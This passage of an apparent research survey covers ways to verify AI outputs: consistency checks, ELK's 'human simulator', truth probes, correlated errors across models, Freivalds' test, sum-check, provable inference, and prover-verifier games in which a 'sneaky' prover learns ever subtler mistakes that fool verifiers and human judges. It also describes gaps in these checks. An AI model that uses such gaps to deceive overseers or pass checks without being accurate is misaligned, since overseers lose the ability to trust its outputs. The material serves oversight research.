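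Training a model to forecast better can make it follow some consistency rules better and others worse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after such training, an 8-billion-parameter model's violations of the rule for "A and B" fell by 75%, but its violations of the negation rule rose by 46%.

### Consistent answers that are false

Suppose an overseer asks ten unrelated yes-or-no questions and their ten negations. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. Requiring opposite answers to each question and its negation rules out 99.9% of them, leaving 2¹⁰, or 1,024. One of these is entirely correct, and each of the others contains at least one pair of false answers. Asking about combinations, such as "Are A and B both true?", can't narrow these down, because each set describes a possible world and every such question can be answered consistently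 with it. Learning one answer from another source would halve the number of remaining sets.

A forecaster who gives every event a 50% probability passes the tests for negation, paraphrases and expected evidence (the last rule in the table above) but provides no information. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate. Andrews proposes a more complete test but acknowledges that even a perfectly coherent set of beliefs can still be terrible.

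Consistency checks are best at catching errors that differ from one answer to the next, and are weak when all the answers follow from the same false account. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a model could come to give such answers. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Someone might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the system's predictions may depend on knowing this even though the camera image looks normal. The developers therefore train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the system has worked out, but they can supply correct answers only for situations that people understand.

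Two kinds of reporter would fit this training equally well. A *direct translator* answers from the system's own knowledge. A *human simulator* answers with what a person who saw the camera footage would believe. If tampering is too sophisticated for people to notice, the human simulator will report that the diamond is in the vault, that nobody has stolen it and that the camera is working. These answers are consistent with one another but may all be false. Christiano and colleagues represent the person's beliefs as a single probability distribution, so in their example the human simulator's answers would satisfy every rule in the table above.

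Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another such reporter, as a counterexample to a proposal to reward varied answers. The reporter uses the system's internal state as a random number to pick a possible world that fits the footage, then answers every question as if that world were real. It too would pass any test of whether its answers are consistent with each other.

#### Looking for truth inside the model

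Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied the negation rule to a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They trained a *probe*, a simple function that reads the model's internal state while it processes a statement and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the probe gives p to a statement and q to its negation, training minimises

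(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term enforces the negation rule, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. A probe that detects truth brings both terms to zero. Training needs no examples labelled true or false.

But other probes do equally well. If the text mentions Alice's opinion on each subject, a probe that detects whether Alice agrees with a statement gives 1 to one member of each pair and 0 to the other, so both terms are again zero. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proves that this objective can't distinguish truth from arbitrary features of this kind. In some of the paper's experiments, the probe learned a character's opinion.

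#### Coherence as a training signal

Later methods train models on answers that fit together, with some success. The one in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) works in rounds:

1. A pretrained model labels a set of questions, and a program removes logical contradictions.
2. The program divides the questions into groups.
3. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels for the other groups, has this copy relabel the group, and again removes contradictions.
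4. It combines the new labels and starts the next round.

This process keeps a label if the model can predict it from the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this and similar methods have performed as well as training on correct labels.

This is compatible with the argument about the 1,024 sets, because these methods favour the consistent set to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability. The choice therefore depends largely on what the model has already learned, which is why *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* calls the whole process semi-supervised. The approach should work where the model has already learned to recognise true answers. In the vault, however, the answers a human would give may be the most predictable set, in which case the method would reinforce them.

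### Agreement among copies

An overseer can also put the same question to two copies of a model, or to two different models, and rely on the answer only if they agree. As with the judges of olympiad proofs described earlier, this helps only if they make mistakes on different questions. If each errs with probability p and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both err is

p² + r · p(1 − p).

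The first term is the probability if the errors are independent, and the second is the extra amount due to shared mistakes. For p = 5%, the formula gives:

| Correlation r | Both wrong | Second wrong if first is wrong | Share of agreed yes-or-no answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |

If the two copies' errors were independent, the second would expose 95% of the first one's mistakes, but if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would miss more than half. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the chance that both are wrong, compared with independent errors.

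#### Separately written programs

In *N-version programming*, a technique much older than language models, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. The system's reliability depends on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

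Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some programmers had made the same conceptual mistake. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs from both universities had these shared faults.

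Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper's limited conclusion was that voting may still help, but calculations that assume independence overstate its reliability.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages. The agents used several developers' models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

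| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

The agents' shared failures also came from a few mistakes. Under the specification, programs must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes enclose them. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs had some failures. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, a correlation of 1.

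Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million inputs, and groups averaged 131. 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the improvement in the average came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the individual failures. The worst groups failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

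#### Shared errors among language models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in a broader study, in which twelve models solved 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. A different model therefore gives an overseer a better second opinion than the same model given a rephrased request.

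The evidence is mixed on whether errors become more alike as models improve, and neither of the two studies discussed here justifies assuming that errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they were more accurate, came from the same developer or had the same underlying architecture. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study failed on more distinctive sets of tests. The 2025 study counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at which tests each program failed.

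Models from different developers also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. These correlations are between errors in stated probabilities, so they can't replace r in the formula above. The range for people comes from earlier research, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

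Repeated runs of one model can agree closely and still share a bias. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examined models' forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed. Repeated forecasts for the same trial typically varied by about two percentage points. But every model's average forecast was too low, from 65.8% for Claude to 71.4% for GPT-5.5, when 75.4% of the trials were completed. Neither more runs nor a second model would have revealed this bias, because all the models erred in the same direction.

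Disagreement between runs was more informative. DeepSeek's forecasts jumped between 0% and 100% for 21% of the trials it forecast repeatedly. An overseer who saw both answers would know that at least one was badly wrong, without waiting for the trial to end.

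## Encodings that let a few random checks expose an error

Running a long calculation twice and comparing the results doubles the computation and misses any mistake that both runs share. A checker can often do better by running a few random checks on a single result. With a well-designed test, the chance of missing an error has a known upper limit that doesn't depend on who or what made the error. The simplest example is matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computing in large neural networks.

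### Checksum rows and columns

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second, by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In 1984 Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham proposed adding totals to the matrices before multiplying them. The first matrix, A, gets an extra row with its column totals, and the second, B, gets an extra column with its row totals:

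```
A:  1  2        B:  5  6 | 11        AB:  19  22 |  41
    3  4            7  8 | 15             43  50 |  93
    ----                                  ------------
    4  6                                  62  72 | 134
```

The last row and column of AB come from the same multiplication as the rest, and in a correct product they hold the totals of the other entries in each column and row. If a faulty chip turned the 22 into 25, the first row would add up to 44 instead of 41 and the second column to 75 instead of 72. The wrong entry lies where they cross and is 3 too high, so the checker can correct it. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the totals add only about 0.2% to the work.

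Huang and Abraham designed this method for hardware faults. It misses errors that cancel out. For example, a product with 20 and 21 in the first row and 42 and 51 in the second has the correct row and column totals even though all four entries are wrong.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds had published a test that replaces fixed totals with random ones. Dumas and Kaltofen (2018), in *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra*, state it in one line: to test whether C is the product of A and B, choose a random list of numbers v and check that

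A(Bv) = Cv.

Multiplying a matrix by v means multiplying each column by the corresponding number in v, then adding the resulting columns. The checker multiplies B by v and then A by the result, so it never computes AB.

Suppose v = (1, 0) and C is the wrong product above. Then Bv is (5, 7) and A(Bv) is (19, 43), but Cv is (20, 42), so the test exposes the error. Choosing (0, 1) also exposes it, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) do not. A checker that picks each number in v by tossing a coin therefore has a 50% chance of catching this error.

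The test catches any wrong product with a probability of at least 50%. If C is wrong, some row of the difference D = AB − C contains a nonzero number d. The test can miss the error only if this row times v is zero. Changing the matching entry of v from 0 to 1 changes that result by d, so at most one of the two choices can give zero.

For n = 1000, the school method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2 billion additions and multiplications. One trial of Freivalds' test takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, or about 6 million operations. Twenty trials take about 120 million, or 6% of the work of recomputing the product, and a wrong product passes all of them with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. The checker can get the same guarantee from a single trial by drawing each entry of v from 2²⁰ different numbers instead of two.

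Faster methods of matrix multiplication exist. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published one in October 2026 that needs about n^2.25 operations, and in November claimed to have proved that no method can use substantially fewer. If that proof is correct, no method can match a trial of Freivalds' test, which needs only about n². Leaving aside constant factors, OpenAI's method needs about 6 times as many operations as one trial for n = 1000 and 32 times as many for n = 1,000,000.

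### Choosing the test after the output

The checker must make the random choice after the output is final. A supplier who knew that the checker would use v = (1, 0) could fill the second column of C with anything, because Cv would not depend on it. In Dumas and Kaltofen's protocols, the supplier, or *prover*, therefore commits to a result first, then the checker sends a random challenge, and the prover responds.

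Often nobody is available to send a challenge, for example when a prover publishes a result for anyone to check later. The *Fiat–Shamir method* instead calculates the challenge from the result with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. Dumas and Kaltofen stress that the hash must cover the input as well as the committed result, so that changing either changes the challenge.

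A dishonest prover can still try many wrong results in private until one produces a challenge that fails to expose the error. If a test misses one error in a million, about a million attempts should be enough, which is little work for a computer. Non-interactive proofs therefore need much lower error rates, such as the 2⁻¹⁰³ of a system described below.

### Spreading one error across the output

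Freivalds' test works because every entry of C can affect Cv. A log of a computation lacks this property. If one of a million steps is wrong, a checker that examines 100 random steps has a one in 10,000 chance of finding the error, even though it may have changed the final answer.

An *error-correcting code* adds redundancy that spreads the error. The Reed–Solomon code treats a list of numbers as points on a curve and extends the curve. For example, the numbers 3, 5 and 7 at positions 0, 1 and 2 lie on the line 3 + 2x. If the last number is 8 instead, the simplest curve through the three points is different, and so are nearly all its other values:

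| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Code for 3, 5, 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 17 | 23 | 30 |

Changing one number altered five of the seven values. In general, k numbers determine a polynomial of degree less than k, and two different such polynomials agree at fewer than k positions. If a log of a million numbers is encoded as two million numbers, the codes for any two different logs disagree at more than half of all positions. Checking twenty random positions would then reveal a difference with probability above 99.9999%.

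The checker tests whether the log follows the rules of the computation, because it has no correct log to compare with. For each step, the protocol takes the difference between the recorded result and the result that the rule requires. In a correct log, all these differences are zero. If even one is not, the polynomial through them is nonzero at most positions, so a random test will probably expose the error. The checker must also make sure that the prover has supplied a valid encoding, or something very close to one, rather than an arbitrary table of numbers, and it can do this by sampling too.

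Logical rules can also become polynomials. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, give the example of "x or y", which becomes x + y − xy. The polynomial gives the right truth value when x and y are 0 or 1, but the checker can also evaluate it at random numbers that have no logical meaning.

### A round of the sum-check protocol

The *sum-check protocol* verifies the total of a polynomial's values without adding them all up. Many larger protocols use it, including the one in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

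Suppose a prover has added up the values of f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy for all combinations of x and y that are 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the total is 11. All calculations use remainders on division by 101, which gives the checker 101 numbers to choose from. The first round goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that the total is 11.
2. It sends the polynomial g(t) = f(t, 0) + f(t, 1), which is 3 + 5t.
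3. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
4. The checker picks a random number, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 23. The prover must now show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 23.

The new claim covers two values instead of four. A second round removes y in the same way, and the checker then calculates f at a single point.

Suppose the prover falsely claims a total of 12. The real g would fail step 3, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 3 + 6t, which gives 3 + 9 = 12. The two lines meet only at t = 0. If the checker picks 4, the false line gives 27, but the real sum is 23, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. Unless the checker picks a number where a false line meets the real one, the last claim is also false, and the checker discovers this when it calculates f.

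A cheating prover escapes detection with probability at most 2/101 over the two rounds. Real systems choose from far more numbers, which makes this probability much smaller. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. With 30, the protocol verifies the sum of more than a billion values in 30 rounds.

### Checking whole computations

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum extended sum-check to any computation that consists of layers of additions and multiplications. At the end of sum-check for one layer, the checker would have to calculate a value that depends on the whole previous layer. Their protocol instead turns this value into a new claim about the previous layer and runs sum-check again. It repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the input, which the checker already has.

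According to Dumas and Kaltofen, the checker's running time is close to proportional to the length of the input, but also grows in proportion to the number of layers. The method therefore saves little on a computation that is one long chain of steps, each depending on the last. The prover takes longer than the computation itself, by a constant or logarithmic factor.

#### Probabilistically checkable proofs

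With a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the prover writes out an encoded proof in advance, and the checker reads only a few randomly chosen parts of it. László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed in 1991 that encoded computations can be checked in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of their length. The input must be encoded too, because a checker that reads so little could not detect a small change to it. In their description, one reliable personal computer could monitor "a herd of supercomputers" running powerful but unreliable software on untested hardware, and only the small checker would have to be trusted.

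The result also covers formal mathematical proofs, so in principle a checker could verify a 17-million-line Lean proof by sampling an encoded version. The PCP theorem of 1992 went further by showing that every statement with a short conventional proof also has an encoded proof that a checker can verify by reading only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. If the statement is false, the checker rejects the proof at least half the time, whatever the prover has written.

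The prover must not be able to change the proof after learning which parts the checker will read. A *Merkle tree* prevents this. The prover hashes the proof's entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single short fingerprint remains. After publishing the fingerprint, the prover can show that an entry belongs to the original proof by supplying one hash for each level of the tree. For two million entries, this takes 21 hashes.

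#### Shorter checks for "unsatisfiable"

Randomness and interaction also help with unsatisfiable formulas, for which nobody knows a proof format that is always short. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) encodes the solver's proof as polynomials and has the checker query two provers about random points. The checker's running time is proportional to the formula's length plus the logarithm of the proof's length, even if the proof is exponentially longer than the formula. In tests on formulas with up to 250 variables, checking was several orders of magnitude faster than with a conventional proof checker, but the provers had an overhead of about 150 times over an ordinary solver.

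The iSMC tool applies similar methods to *model checking*, which determines whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a logical property. When the prover was limited to 15 minutes, the checker never took more than 3.6 seconds, and its chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in four million. The solver was on average almost six times slower than a standard tool.

Both protocols assume that a prover answers some questions without using what it learned from earlier ones. The checker can't confirm this. Czerner and colleagues therefore consider multi-prover protocols suitable for catching faults, but not for defending against a deliberate attack.

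### Proofs that a given model produced an output

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted AI model can't tell whether the provider used a cheaper model than promised. With *provable inference*, the provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and attaches to each reply a cryptographic proof that a model with those weights produced it from the prompt. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced one such system, FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented another.

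Matrix products suit sum-check well, but some steps in a language model are not additions or multiplications. Both systems replace these steps with table lookups and prove that the lookups are correct. They also replace the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because a proof requires each step to have exactly one correct result. Computers normally round as they go, and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers, so the same model can give different outputs for the same prompt.

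Liang and colleagues instead leave the awkward steps out of the proof. The proof takes the results of those steps as given, so it establishes the output's correctness only if those results are right.

#### Cost

The FlashProve figures in this table come mostly from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and the Sable figures come from Solberg.

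| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Parameters | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active for each token | 32 billion |
| Tokens covered by one proof | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Proving speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Checking time on one CPU thread or core | about 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
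| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, the same number would take about nine seconds. Other systems are still much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens for GPT-2 Large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, took almost nine minutes on 32 CPU threads.

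The two overheads in the table are not directly comparable, because FlashProve's developers measured theirs against a standard serving system, while Solberg measured Sable's against Sable's own serving system. Solberg estimates that the two systems take about the same time per token and active parameter, except on models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as Llama 4 Maverick, where Sable is 6 to 11 times slower.

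Checking a proof takes 19 seconds, while Sable's GPU can compute the 4,096 tokens in about two. The advantage is that the checker needs neither a GPU nor the weights. This matters most for closed models, whose providers keep the weights secret, but Sable's proofs gradually reveal information about those weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends the current version for open-weight models.

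#### What each proof covers

A FlashProve proof normally checks only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. Solberg says that an optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly, and that the system can't detect when a provider cuts a reply short. Sable checks every generated token, the random choices among possible tokens, and the rule for when to stop.

Whole-number arithmetic also changes the model. In one set of texts, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice as the original for 86.3% of tokens. Some of these differences may be harmless, since two newer models, once converted, scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But a provider that wants to prove its replies must serve the converted model, or the proof will cover a model its customers aren't using.

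The trusted base includes the checking software. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, and wrote both a fast checker in C++ and a slow reference checker in Lean. Both checkers gave the same result on every test proof. However, according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so a person still has to compare them.

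#### Sampling the original computation

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes a way to avoid converting the model. The provider runs it as usual and commits to a record of the computation. A proof then covers randomly selected blocks, allowing for small rounding differences. If a share σ of the computation is wrong and the proof covers k blocks, the chance of catching an error is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

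If half the computation is wrong, checking 105 random blocks will miss the error with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing the check with such an error. If only a tenth is wrong, the same protection requires checking 691 blocks.

This should catch a provider that sends requests to a cheaper model, because nearly every block would be wrong. But the samples come from the computation itself rather than from an encoding that spreads errors, so small changes can go undetected. At the default setting, the guarantee doesn't cover a provider that replaces just under half of the words in every reply. Song explicitly excludes attackers who run the full model and then alter a few words. The method is also at an early stage. Producing a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

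#### Correct execution and true answers

These proofs all show that a computation was carried out as specified, not that its answer is true. If a model invents a court case, an honest provider can still prove that the model produced that output. Liang and colleagues state that their protocol does not prove the quality of the model, and *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* notes a similar limit for proofs that an agent has followed a policy.

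The proofs can still help an overseer who has other evidence about the model. Constantin mentions that independent evaluators could confirm that the provider serves the model they tested, and that regulators could check that a provider's chips run only approved models. With this kind of proof, an overseer can apply the results of a safety test to the model in use, but that model will also have any flaw the test missed.

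## Training models to write outputs that a weaker checker can verify

Because arithmetic has exact rules, a cryptographic proof can show that a model ran correctly. Ordinary English has no such rules, so an overseer has to read the model's explanation, and the overseer is often less skilled than the model. Developers can train the model to write explanations that a weaker model can check, hoping that people will also find them easier to check.

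### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training two neural networks against each other on yes-or-no questions. The stronger network, the *prover*, sends a message to the weaker one, the *verifier*, which then answers the question. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers, but rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes". Their rewards align when the correct answer is "yes", but when it is "no", the prover is rewarded for misleading the verifier, so the verifier does best to rely only on claims it can check.

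In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the position of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If there was no blue plus, the prover sent the position of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and optimised the messages directly to fool it. The verifier still rejected nearly every false claim, while one trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them.

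They also proved that the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first:

- If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can simply choose one that gives the right answer to that question, and it learns nothing about checking.
- If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing, since any information could help the verifier answer "no".
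- If both commit at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover, because neither gains by changing alone.
- If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, every equilibrium gives a verifier that is both complete and sound.

In an equilibrium here, the prover responds as well as it can to the verifier's strategy, and the verifier cannot do better by choosing another strategy.

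### OpenAI's experiment with school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used models from the GPT-4 family. The prover wrote full solutions to grade-school word problems with known answers, and the verifier scored how likely each solution was to be right. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

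One model played two provers, depending on its prompt. The "helpful" prover had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier. The "sneaky" prover had to write wrong ones that convinced it. Each round of training had two phases:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.
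2. A fresh copy of the prover learned by reinforcement learning against this verifier, in both roles.

Each new verifier therefore learned from the wrong solutions that had fooled earlier ones, and the sneaky prover had to find new kinds of mistakes. (A later section covers what happens when the verifier stays fixed.)

#### The rewards

The prover wrote several solutions to each problem, and each solution's reward depended on how far its score was above or below their average. The table applies the rule to four solutions with invented scores.

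| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but very convincing | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Correct and fairly convincing | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The theory requires the helpful prover to receive more reward for any correct solution than for any wrong one. The rule in the third row does not meet this requirement, because the prover loses less reward for a wrong solution that scores 0.2 above average than for a correct one that scores below average.

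Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two provers developed different styles, so the verifier could tell which one had written a solution without checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could indeed tell the provers apart throughout training with the correctness-first reward. With the reward in the table, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance by the last round.

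#### More subtle mistakes

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's mistakes changed across training rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote 5 × 9 = 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A calculator would expose the first mistake but not the second, because 3 × 5 = 15 and 5 × 15 = 75 are both correct.

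#### Human judges

To test whether the training also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 paid judges 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgments.

When training rewarded only correct answers, the prover's solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, judges made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. With the game, judges became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they did about as well on these as on solutions from the initial model, which had learned from human-written mathematics and solved far fewer problems.

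Judges became worse at assessing the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. This suggests that mistakes a small model struggles to find are also hard for people to find, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot study with ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline.

#### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of OpenAI's helpful prover at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that the prover-verifier game achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone.

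This may overstate how much accuracy must be lost to make solutions checkable. The prover's solution was both its reasoning and its explanation, so pressure to explain clearly also restricted how it could reason. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting one model reason freely and having another turn its work into a readable solution.

#### How weak the verifier can be

The method worked with verifiers that had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute. With 1/10,000, training became unstable, and the prover filled its solutions with repeated phrases such as "let us define some useful notations". A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool in later rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Poorly chosen training settings may explain both failures, but the verifier's relative size could also be the cause. A very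 weak verifier may be unable to follow any solution, and a sneaky prover may more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee tested a version of the two-model suggestion. They trained a *solver* only to produce correct answers, then froze it. A *translator* rewrote the solver's work for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. When playing the sneaky role, it had to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it was given the correct answer so that it could avoid it.

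They proved that, if the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- **Faithfulness.** The translator always gives the same answer as the solver.
- **Completeness.** The verifier accepts the translation whenever that answer is correct.
- **Soundness.** The verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer.

Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness also required the prover to solve every problem. Kim and Lee's definition does not require this, so a system can be perfectly checkable under it even if its solver often makes mistakes.

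For their experiment, they used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, both old and small models. Accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems was:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained in the joint game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so separating the tasks almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. This is not very surprising, because the training penalised any change to the answer. It is less clear whether the translations were easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that they became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the second verifier than the first. But the study had no human judges and used only one dataset. The solver was also wrong 43% of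 the time, and a faithful translator preserves those errors, so an overseer would depend on the verifier to catch them.

The 22.3% figure is a poor estimate of the legibility tax because Kim and Lee's joint prover had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. The format tax also shrank when models could reason first.

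Like a citation attached afterwards, a translation may also not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Whether a trained verifier can be sound

A trained verifier, unlike the checker for self-proving models, has no proof of soundness. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem instead derives soundness from equilibrium.

At equilibrium, the verifier must reject every wrong solution. A perfect verifier would make no errors, so a verifier that commits first and chooses optimally must also make none on the solutions it receives. If it would give a positive score to a wrong solution that the sneaky prover has not yet written, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by writing that solution, so the game would not be in equilibrium.

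The argument assumes that the sneaky prover can write any solution and always finds the most rewarding one. A real language model finds only some of the solutions that would fool the verifier, and neural network training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues aim only for an approximate, local one. Anil and colleagues warn that such a system could behave unexpectedly if used before it reaches equilibrium.

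Researchers can attack a finished verifier to see how long it resists being fooled. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against frozen verifiers, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these provers fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. Two of them could still fool a verifier one-tenth the size of that one until the fourth round. Fooling the verifier therefore became harder, but a longer attack or a stronger model might still succeed. The formal definition also covers only attackers from the same family of models as the helpful prover.

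"Wrong" also has a narrow meaning here. Both studies labelled a solution as correct if its final answer matched an answer key, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out counted as correct. Even a verifier at a perfect equilibrium would establish only that the answer is right, not that the reasoning is. Relying on an answer key is also a limitation because overseers most need help with problems that have none. Kirchner and colleagues hope that the training will carry over to such problems but did not test this.

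Calling such a verifier "sound" without qualification is therefore misleading, because researchers have tested it only against particular attackers.

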